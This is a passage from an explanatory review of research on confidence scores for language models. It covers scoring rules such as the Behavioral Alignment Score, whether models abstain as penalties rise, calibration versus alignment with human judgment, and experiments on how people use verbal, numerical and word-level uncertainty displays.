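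*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this result to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966. In 1989 Mark Schervish showed that essentially every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of these losses, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, or log loss, weights each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), so it gives the most weight to users whose thresholds are near 0 or 1.

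### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, built a metric for language models from the choice between answering and abstaining. At threshold t, their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) gives 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The penalty is the value of L that makes t the decision threshold. The model answers whenever its stated confidence s is at least t, and the metric averages the result over all thresholds with equal weight:

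Right answer: ∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s

Wrong answer: ∫₀ˢ −t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

An answer with 0.9 confidence scores 0.9 if it is right and −1.40 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with 0.99 confidence scores −3.62. The best possible average score is 1, and there is no lower limit.

Honest reporting gives the best expected score. If the answer is right with probability p, a stated confidence of s earns s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s) on average. The derivative with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above p, so the expected score is highest at s = p. If the model slightly overstates its confidence, it also answers for users whose thresholds lie between p and s, for whom the answer is not worth the risk.

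Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to answer questions and rate their confidence on SimpleQA, MedQA (multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam) and AIME, the mathematics competition. Every model scored below zero on SimpleQA, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini, and above zero on MedQA.

BAS mixes accuracy with the quality of the confidence scores, so it needs a point of comparison. The last column below uses the formula to calculate what each model would have earned by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time:

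| Model and test | Accuracy | BAS | BAS with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss, AIME | 75.0% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, AIME | 11.7% | −5.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, MedQA | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Medium, SimpleQA | 20.2% | −1.26 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SimpleQA | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.02 |

GPT-oss scored much better than GPT-4o on AIME, partly because it solved far more problems. But GPT-4o could have avoided almost all of its loss by stating low confidence. GPT-oss did better than it would have by stating the same confidence every time, so its confidence scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's good score on MedQA is no better than it would have earned by saying "91%" every time.

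In the two SimpleQA rows, Llama and Mistral Medium have nearly the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but Llama gives more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%, a difference these older metrics can miss. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, and using the most probable one, raised its BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25.

Wu and colleagues also corrected the confidence scores of five models using a mapping fitted to 1,000 other SimpleQA questions. ECE fell from 60–89% to at most 6%, but BAS rose only to about zero. Llama reached 0.024, barely above the 0.020 it would get from constant confidence. The corrected scores were no longer misleading, but they left people with few answers they could rely on.

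### Whose thresholds does the metric represent?

In a table comparing six metrics, Wu and colleagues list BAS as the only one with a decision-theoretic derivation. The result for the Brier score contradicts this. In fact, BAS is made from the same losses:

BAS = accuracy − average over t of (decision loss at t)/(1 − t)

Dividing by 1 − t gives high thresholds more weight. The formula gives s for a right answer. For a wrong one, it gives the negative of the integral of t/(1 − t) from 0 to s, which is s + ln(1 − s). Unlike log loss, BAS gives abstaining a fixed score of zero and penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. A right answer given at 0.01 confidence loses less than 1 point of BAS, while log loss penalizes it as much as a wrong answer given at 0.99. Wu and colleagues found that BAS and log loss were highly correlated because the models were much more often overconfident than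 underconfident.

Giving every threshold equal weight implies an odd group of users. On the BAS scale, a right answer always earns the same amount, so the tenant's check always costs 20 euros. At a threshold of t, acting on a wrong answer therefore costs 20/(1 − t) euros. Half of the users would lose between 20 and 40 euros by acting on a wrong answer, and only one in a hundred would lose more than 2,000.

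The one user in a hundred whose threshold is above 0.99 can dominate the score. To avoid an infinite penalty, Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so a wrong answer at 100% confidence gets −8.21. More than half of this penalty comes from thresholds above 0.99. With a cap of 0.999999, the same answer would get −12.82. A low score such as GPT-4o's −5.06 therefore depends partly on the choice of cap, although a user would see "100%" in either case.

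The Brier score doesn't represent the tenants either, because it represents a group in which everyone has the same amount at stake and the price of a check varies evenly from zero to that amount.

Wu and colleagues provide a version of BAS with adjustable weights and show that honest reporting remains optimal. When they put more weight on high thresholds, GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61, but the ranking of the three models stayed the same on every dataset. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) makes a similar adjustment for medical risk predictions. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a two-parameter family of weights whose symmetric case gives the Brier score.

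*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) recommends a simpler solution from weather forecasting, the Murphy diagram, which plots the average loss at each threshold. A city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks when the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60% can look up the forecast's average loss at 60%. The cost columns in the tenants' table can be read the same way. If most users of a tenancy service have between 100 and 500 euros at stake, its developer should report the losses for thresholds from 0.8 to 0.96 and compare methods only within that range.

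### Whether models respond to the stakes

BAS assumes that someone applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models apply the threshold themselves. In their framework, RiskEval, they told models that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a stated number of points. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, which moved the decision threshold from 0.09 to 0.99. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions).

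The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if software had applied the optimal rule to each model's stated confidence. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided each score by 1 plus the penalty so that results for different penalties could be averaged.

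| Model | Average confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking version | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | −0.853 | −0.169 |

The rule helped all ten models, but they all still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. The rule is optimal only if the stated confidence is correct, and these models were badly overconfident. GPT-5 nano came closest to 0 because it was the least confident on average, so the rule withheld more of its answers. On GSM8K, where GPT-5 nano was underconfident, the rule lowered its score at high penalties from 0.005 to 0.002.

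Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model's decision matched the one implied by its confidence. This match rate can also be misleading. At high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest match rate of the ten models (62%) but the worst score under the optimal rule (−0.462). Its stated confidence was so high that it often implied answering.

Larger models have done better. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 similar instructions on SimpleQA in February 2026. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, telling GPT-5 about the scoring raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that decisions followed confidence. Without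 a stated threshold, Qwen 80B tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 67.5%. When given a threshold, it weighted its own confidence about one and a half times as heavily as the threshold.

A model can abstain more often without taking the stakes into account. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models also barely responded to the threshold when they were given the probability that their answer was correct, so better confidence estimates alone would not have solved the problem.

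These open models are small, and the four larger models date from the second half of 2025, so current ones may follow such instructions better. A developer can also apply the threshold in software instead of relying on the model to follow it. When Moon did so, using confidence scores corrected on questions from the same datasets, the system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, this clearly beat asking the models to abstain. But a correction learned on TriviaQA failed on PopQA, another set of factual questions, where the system did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than if it had always abstained. A tenancy service would therefore need graded answers to tenancy questions before it could trust a threshold of 0.8 or 0.96.

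### Exam questions with realistic costs

BAS and RiskEval both penalize mistakes, but their evaluations used exam and trivia questions with answer keys. GPT-4o's BAS was 0.70 on MedQA, −1.30 on SimpleQA and −5.06 on AIME, so the same model can score well on one task and very badly on another. These results don't show how GPT-4o would score on questions about deposits.

RiskEval's instructions also resemble those of an exam, addressing the model as "a careful expert test-taker" and stating the penalty as a number. A penalty of 24 points gives the same threshold as the tenant's 500-euro loss, but she would be more likely to write that she can't afford to lose her deposit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated scoring rule have more ecological validity, because users rarely specify a threshold. They suggest that such tests could measure whether a model judges the seriousness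 of a mistake from the context.

Results with a stated rule may not predict how a model responds to the tenant's wording. In Moon's experiments, the abstention rate at the same threshold of 0.75 was 24% when the prompt described it as a points penalty, and 35% and 10% with two other paraphrases. A more direct test would be to give a model the tenant's question in her own words, with 5, 100 or 500 euros at stake, and count how often it tells her to get the answer checked.

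## Why calibrated confidence may not improve a person's decisions

The threshold rule leads to good decisions only if people use confidence scores the way the calculation assumes. The simplest case is a tenant who knows nothing about an answer except its score. If the score is calibrated, her best policy is to act whenever it is above her threshold (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023, *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*).

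Users often know things that the model doesn't, they may treat a confidence score of 0.9 as if it meant 0.75, and their reading of a score may change with experience. Devic and colleagues draw on research about such users to argue that calibrated probabilities may be the wrong goal for uncertainty quantification. Much of the evidence comes from studies that used photographs, card games and simulated advice rather than answers written by a language model.

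### Knowledge that the model doesn't have

Suppose tenants read each answer before they see its score, and feel either sure or unsure that it is right. The model gives only two scores, 0.7 and 0.6, and the four combinations of score and feeling in the table are equally common. Acting on a wrong answer costs 60 euros and checking an answer costs 20, so the threshold is 1 − 20/60, or about 0.67.

| Score | Tenant's feeling | Share right | Average cost of acting | Cost of checking | Better choice |
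|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Sure | 50% | 30 | 20 | Check |
| 0.7 | Unsure | 90% | 6 | 20 | Act |
| 0.6 | Sure | 80% | 12 | 20 | Act |
| 0.6 | Unsure | 40% | 36 | 20 | Check |

Suppose a model answers tenants' questions and gives each answer a confidence score. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are right and 60% of those scored 0.6 are right. But when a tenant feels sure, an answer scored 0.6 is more likely to be right than one scored 0.7. In those cases she should act on the answer with the lower score and check the one with the higher score, which hardly anyone would do. A tenant who trusts higher scores more will therefore make mistakes when she feels sure.

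With the best choices, tenants pay an average of 14.50 euros. Those who follow the score alone pay 19 euros. If their trust rises with both the score and their own feeling, the lowest average they can reach is 17 euros, which requires acting on every answer except those that are scored 0.6 and leave them unsure.

A popular misconception could produce such a pattern. If many people wrongly believe that landlords can never charge for stains, the belief may be common both among tenants and in the model's training text. Tenants and the model would then both be confident in the false belief because it is widespread.

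Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many cases in which the scores are perfectly calibrated but nobody who trusts higher confidence more can decide optimally. This can happen even when the score is the true probability given all of the model's inputs. The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are, so Devic and colleagues overstate it when they summarize it as proof that calibrated models are always suboptimal for people who combine them with their own predictions.

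The proposed remedy is human alignment. A score is aligned with a person's own confidence if answers never become less likely to be right when the score, the person's confidence or both go up. The largest violation in the example is 0.4, because accuracy at a score of 0.7 falls from 90% to 50% as the tenant goes from unsure to sure. With perfect alignment, a person can make the best decisions by trusting higher confidence more. If violations are small, the best decisions they can make this way are only slightly worse.

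A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. The tenant would first state how sure she is, and then see a score of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.4 instead of 0.7 or 0.6. With these scores, the ordinary threshold rule would lower her average cost to 14.50 euros. This is still calibration, but within smaller groups of cases. It requires graded answers for each level of confidence and a chatbot that asks users how sure they are before showing a score.

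Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first analyzed 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people, who had judged paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes with AI advice. Alignment was nearly perfect only for the city photographs, the only task in which people with advice did better than the AI alone. Because the four tasks also differed in many other ways, this comparison can't show that alignment was the reason.

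In a later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) kept the task the same and varied the alignment. The researchers recruited 703 people for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups, but the researchers controlled which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, they made piles look less red when they had more red cards than the AI's confidence implied, and more red when they had fewer.

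When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. No calibration metric could have revealed this difference. However, the groups also saw differently biased cards, which may have affected their decisions in other ways.

A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but with scores recalibrated to players' own confidence. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and the share of best final guesses rose by only about two percentage points. A developer can change the scores but not what users know, so this small gain better indicates what realignment might achieve in a product.

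### Does exaggerated confidence help?

People may also give a score too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this in the same four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

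| Task | People before advice | People after advice | Advice alone | Share of responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 52% |
| City in a photograph | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 56% |
| Sarcasm in online comments | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 35% |
| Income above $50,000 | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 48% |

People changed their responses only about half the time, although they would have been more accurate in every task if they had always followed the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find a more persuasive set of confidence scores. The recommended answer stayed the same, but its confidence became:

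Confidence shown = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

A is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer, α stretches the scores, and β sets a minimum. For example, if α and β are both 1, a confidence of 50% becomes 73% and 80% becomes 92%.

New US participants, 50 per task, were randomly assigned to see either the original or the exaggerated scores. Exaggerating the scores improved accuracy in nearly all tasks. Among UK participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

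This finding depends on the advice being more accurate than the people receiving it. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone were right 64%, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Participants also received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the modified scores can mislead users, and they don't recommend the method for practical use.

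Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite in a task using city photographs. Their AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when average confidence matched accuracy, but by only 7.2 points when the AI was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. Just over a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognized the miscalibration. People with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and this AI gave more of it than the one in Vodrahalli's experiment, which may explain the different result.

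### When people and models do better together

A person working with a model can in principle be more accurate than either alone, but often isn't. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 images, three of which showed melanomas. Participants were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after seeing a classifier's predictions, while the classifier alone was right 80% of the time. Participants could still have improved on the classifier, which labeled one melanoma benign with 94% confidence when 86% of them had initially recognized it as cancer. On the images that the classifier got wrong, its advice made people less accurate.

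Cao and colleagues compared four displays: no confidence, the classifier's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage and a calibrated frequency. Calibrating the percentage brought no significant benefit. People became more likely to switch to the classifier's answer as its confidence rose, but only when they saw the frequency display. Even then, they switched to wrong answers in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 when no confidence was shown.

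This is weak evidence against calibration. Only about a dozen participants saw each display, and calibration lowered the average confidence only from 0.88 to 0.80. The frequency message was also unusual. At 72% confidence, participants read that the AI would call 72 out of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those would actually be benign. This applies the 72% twice, whereas a calibrated 72% means that 72 of 100 such predictions are right. People may have been reacting to this wording rather than to frequencies in general.

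Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when a person and a model together make smaller errors than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. They assume that, for each type of case, the person's error with the model's help lies between the two separate errors:

Combined error = (1 − w) × model's error + w × person's error

The weight w is how much the person relies on their own judgment. In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the two types of patient are equally common:

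| Patients | Doctor's error | Model's error | Doctor's weight on own judgment | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor does well by relying mostly on the model for type 1 patients and mostly on her own judgment for type 2 patients. If she gave her own judgment the same weight for every patient, she could never do better than both the model alone and herself alone. Doing better than both, which is called complementarity, is also impossible if either the doctor or the model is better for every type of patient.

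Despite the overall gain, type 2 patients get larger errors than they would from the doctor alone (0.46 instead of 0.35). Donahue and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, complementarity always increases error on at least one type of case compared with the person alone. An average improvement could therefore hide harm to a particular group of patients.

A calibrated score helps a doctor only if it moves the weight she gives the model's advice in the right direction. She needs to know how reliable the model is for this patient and how reliable she is herself, but the score covers only the model. People are often poor judges of their own reliability. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that correcting people's confidence in their own judgments improved their results with AI advice. They rejected correct advice less often, but accepted wrong advice as often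 as before.

### Can people learn to correct a score?

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, used the AI's confidence to decide whether it was right, and then got feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score was useful. The AI was right half the time in every group.

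| AI confidence | Best cut-off | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 0.75 | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 0.25 | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 0.50, with lower scores better | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with overconfident or underconfident scores as with standard ones. They had much more trouble with reversed scores, where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Participants counted as failing to learn if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. The tenant who feels sure faces a similar reversal, and hers is harder to spot because it disappears when she feels unsure.

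Li and Steyvers describe how people read a score with a formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the score shown, v is the accuracy the person expects, b is their general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to the score. Both b and w change after each trial in response to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. At the start, the average participant took a score of 50% to mean about 65% accuracy.

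The experiment is better evidence that people can learn a cut-off score separating right answers from wrong ones than that they can learn probabilities. The way the researchers generated the scores implies that more than 99% of the answers shown with 70% confidence were right, so even the standard scores weren't calibrated. Participants could do well by learning the cut-off, without learning how often answers at each score were right.

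Few chatbot users get such prompt feedback. The tenant may find out only weeks later whether the advice about her deposit was right, and she may never ask a similar question again. If she ignores a correct answer, she may never learn that it was correct. A programmer who immediately runs generated code gets feedback more like the participants', although tests can miss faults. Users also ask about many subjects, and a correction learned from recipes could be wrong for tenancy law.

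Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can correct scores themselves, designers could accept more miscalibration to protect other qualities, such as accuracy. That is reasonable only for users who get frequent, prompt feedback on similar questions. Feedback can also have side effects when people can use their own judgment instead of the AI's. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave people feedback and told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three-quarters then recognized the miscalibration, but people also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before, and people's results didn't improve.

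### Letting software combine or delegate

Software could weigh the person's judgment against the model's, or decide which of them should answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail even if the person and the model are each calibrated for some grouping of cases. When software combines their predictions, it usually gets probabilities from the model but only a single answer from the person, so it can't distinguish a firm opinion from a guess. In simulations, the combined predictions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 within the model's groups of cases, but 0.09 or 0.14 within the person's.

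Combining a model's prediction with a person's can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model extracts everything relevant from a photograph and correctly gives an answer an 80% probability. A person who is right 80% of the time looks at the same photograph and agrees. A formula that treats the two judgments as independent multiplies their odds of 4 to 1, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%, although the photograph supports only 80%. In tests with 28,997 human classifications of images, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined predictions. The best-calibrated model did give the best combined predictions in a test on skin lesions, where a simulated person had only information that the model lacked.

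With delegation, a separate program decides whether the person or the model should answer each question, so it has to predict when the person will do better. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it can't do this reliably when the person's advantage comes from information hidden from the program. For example, a tenancy service can't infer from a tenant's short question about a stain that she has photographs of it from the day she moved in.

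*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* proposes that the AI should instead aim to recover right answers the person missed without undoing the person's correct judgments. The person first lists the answers they consider possible. The AI then removes some and adds others, using two thresholds on a single score.

### The case for calibrated scores

Calibration still has a strong defence. Answers with a calibrated confidence of 90% are right about 90% of the time, so users for whom errors have different consequences can set their own thresholds for relying on an answer. An exaggerated score suits only the users and stakes that the developer had in mind.

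Suppose a tenant has a sensitivity of 0.5 in Li and Steyvers's formula and no general bias, so she treats a calibrated score of 0.9 as 0.75. She has 100 euros at stake and acts without checking only above a threshold of 0.8, so she pays 20 euros for a check, although acting would cost her only 10 on average. If she saw 0.99 instead, she would treat it as about 0.91 and act, saving 10 euros on average. A second tenant takes scores literally and has 500 euros at stake. If she sees 0.9, she pays 20 euros for a check, but if she sees 0.99, she acts and loses 50 euros on average, 30 more than the check costs.

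Vodrahalli and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that the best distortion depends on the user and can mean understating confidence instead of exaggerating it. A developer would need a reliable model of each user's reactions, and those reactions could change once users noticed the scores were inflated.

The research on human alignment also gives less reason to abandon calibration than Devic and colleagues suggest, because the remedy it proposes is finer calibration. If tenants ignore a calibrated confidence of 90%, the developer can respond without showing anyone a false number, either by changing how the interface explains the figure or by asking tenants for their own view first and calibrating separately for those who feel sure and those who feel unsure.

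## What people do with the uncertainty a language model shows

Most experiments in the previous section used classifiers, simulated advice or abstract signals. A language model answers in prose, and a product can show doubt about the answer as a phrase, a number, a highlighted word or a diagram. Researchers who develop UQ methods seldom test whether any of these helps. Devic and colleagues mark only two of the first 37 papers in their annotated list as having involved people. One calibrates expressions such as "maybe" and "likely" in both people and language models. The other presents LACIE, a training method that treats calibration as a problem between a speaker and a listener. Its developers had annotators accept or reject a model's answers, but annotators don't bear the consequences of accepting a wrong one.

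Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) similarly complained in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that many of the papers they built on gave collaboration between people and AI as their motive, but none had tested its uncertainty estimates on users. The evidence therefore comes from a few experiments, which don't all measure the same thing.

### Four outcomes that studies call trust

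Researchers often use "trust" for several outcomes that can change independently:

| Outcome | In the tenant's case | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | How likely she thinks the answer is to be right | A rating or percentage |
| Agreement | Whether she adopts the model's answer | Share of final answers that match the model's |
| Checking | Whether she looks up the rule or asks an adviser | Clicks, searches or checks |
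| Quality of the decision | Whether she ends up better off | Share of final answers that are right |

Agreeing with the model more often helps only when the model is right, and extra checking is worthwhile only if it finds enough mistakes to justify the effort. A warning could make the tenant doubt the answer without changing what she does, or it could send her to a government website that she misreads.

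### Doubt in words

People respond strongly to the wording of an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Reliance |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
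| I'm completely sure it's | 92% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart, and a developer might easily treat them as synonyms.

*“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* reports that the numerical levels of doubt behind uncertainty phrases differ substantially between models and people. The paper proposes an algorithm that learns from a model's answers how much confidence each phrase should stand for. A developer can use it to find out what "very likely" means when the model uses it, but not how a reader will interpret it.

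The grammatical person of a warning may also matter. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. The paper also cites a 2025 study of verbalized uncertainty by Xu, Song and Lee as evidence that the format of a warning changes its effect.

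Phrases of doubt can help only if they appear with the right answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of a model's internal confidence reaches the reader through its ordinary explanations. They showed 122 people a model's answers with explanations, 40 questions each, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. The next table compares how well the model's internal confidence and the readers' estimates separated right from wrong answers, measured by AUROC:

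| Questions and model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance, and on the exam questions they mostly overestimated the models.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had prompted a language model to write so that they sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. People were more confident in the answers when the explanations sounded surer or were longer, but long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

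Telling a model to sound unsure sometimes changed its reasoning as well as its tone. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered a question about two carts that collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to sound unsure of that answer, it suggested that the carts might move in different directions after the collision.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, readers' estimates of how likely the model was to be right were better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than with the default explanations. But people's own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate.

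The format of the task explains much of this result. Each exam question had four options. If the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right and the reader knows nothing about the subject, each of the other options has a 20% chance. The reader should switch only when the chance for the model's answer falls below 25%. Few questions had confidence below 40%, so even a perfect warning would rarely have justified a different choice. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The tenant can make better use of a 40% score because she can ask an adviser.

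*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a training method that rewards a model for long answers from which readers can make calibrated forecasts on related questions. In evaluations by both people and language models, Llama 2 7B trained this way was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and its answers were about as accurate. A calibrated forecast is a good measure of trust, but it doesn't measure what the reader would do next.

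### A number beside the answer

A percentage avoids the ambiguity of words. Kapoor and colleagues split 181 people into groups of about 20 and gave each person 60 multiple-choice exam questions. Most groups saw a model's answer with a confidence score. Some scores came from an estimator trained on graded answers, some from prompting the model, and some were random numbers. Other participants saw answers without scores, or no answers at all.

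With the trained estimator's scores, people agreed more often with high-confidence answers and less often with low-confidence ones. They didn't do this with random scores. Most of the prompted scores were close together, so people had little basis for adjusting to them. People can therefore notice whether a score is informative, at least when they learn the right answer after every question, as they did here.

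Average accuracy was still about the same with all these scores. By far the largest difference was between having a model's answer and not having one. Kapoor and colleagues, who call their study preliminary, found that scores mainly helped the participants who did worst, but the bottom quarter of a group of 20 is only five people.

Some participants described using the scores as rough cut-offs. One became sceptical below 50%, another usually accepted anything above 45%, and a third was comfortable above 40%. These cut-offs are too high for someone guessing among four options, who should use 25%, but they make more sense for someone with some knowledge of the subject. Another participant ignored the scores and relied on the model whenever they had no idea of the answer, which was a good strategy on this test.

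### Marking words and steps

A single number for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail, using the same answers each time. They recruited 275 people in the United States and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. The other 192 mostly had university degrees, and none had medical jobs. Each saw one of four randomly assigned displays, with 48 people per display:

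- The baseline showed the answer with no measure of uncertainty.
- The whole-answer display added one uncertainty score, drawn as a red bar.
- The step display broke the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score, and connected them in a diagram.
- The word display coloured each word a darker red the less probable it had been when the model generated it.

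For the word display, the software calculated each word's uncertainty as 1 minus the length-adjusted probability of its tokens. Users could set a threshold so that the software marked only the more uncertain words.

Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o mini had written all the answers in advance, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or use a Google search panel before deciding. The table gives the main results, with a dagger for statistically significant differences from the baseline:

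| Measure | Baseline | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model's answer, 1 to 5 | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09† | 3.96† | 4.16 |
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%† |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8%† | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7%† | No significant change |
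| Final answer right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Each display had a different effect, but none made people's answers significantly more accurate. The displays also did not significantly change how long people took or how they rated the system afterwards.

Marking words made people agree with answers more often, although a warning is meant to do the opposite. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% for right answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong ones, so the benefit of the first change was nearly offset by the harm of the second. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people, which is plausible because a reader may take every unmarked word as approved. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

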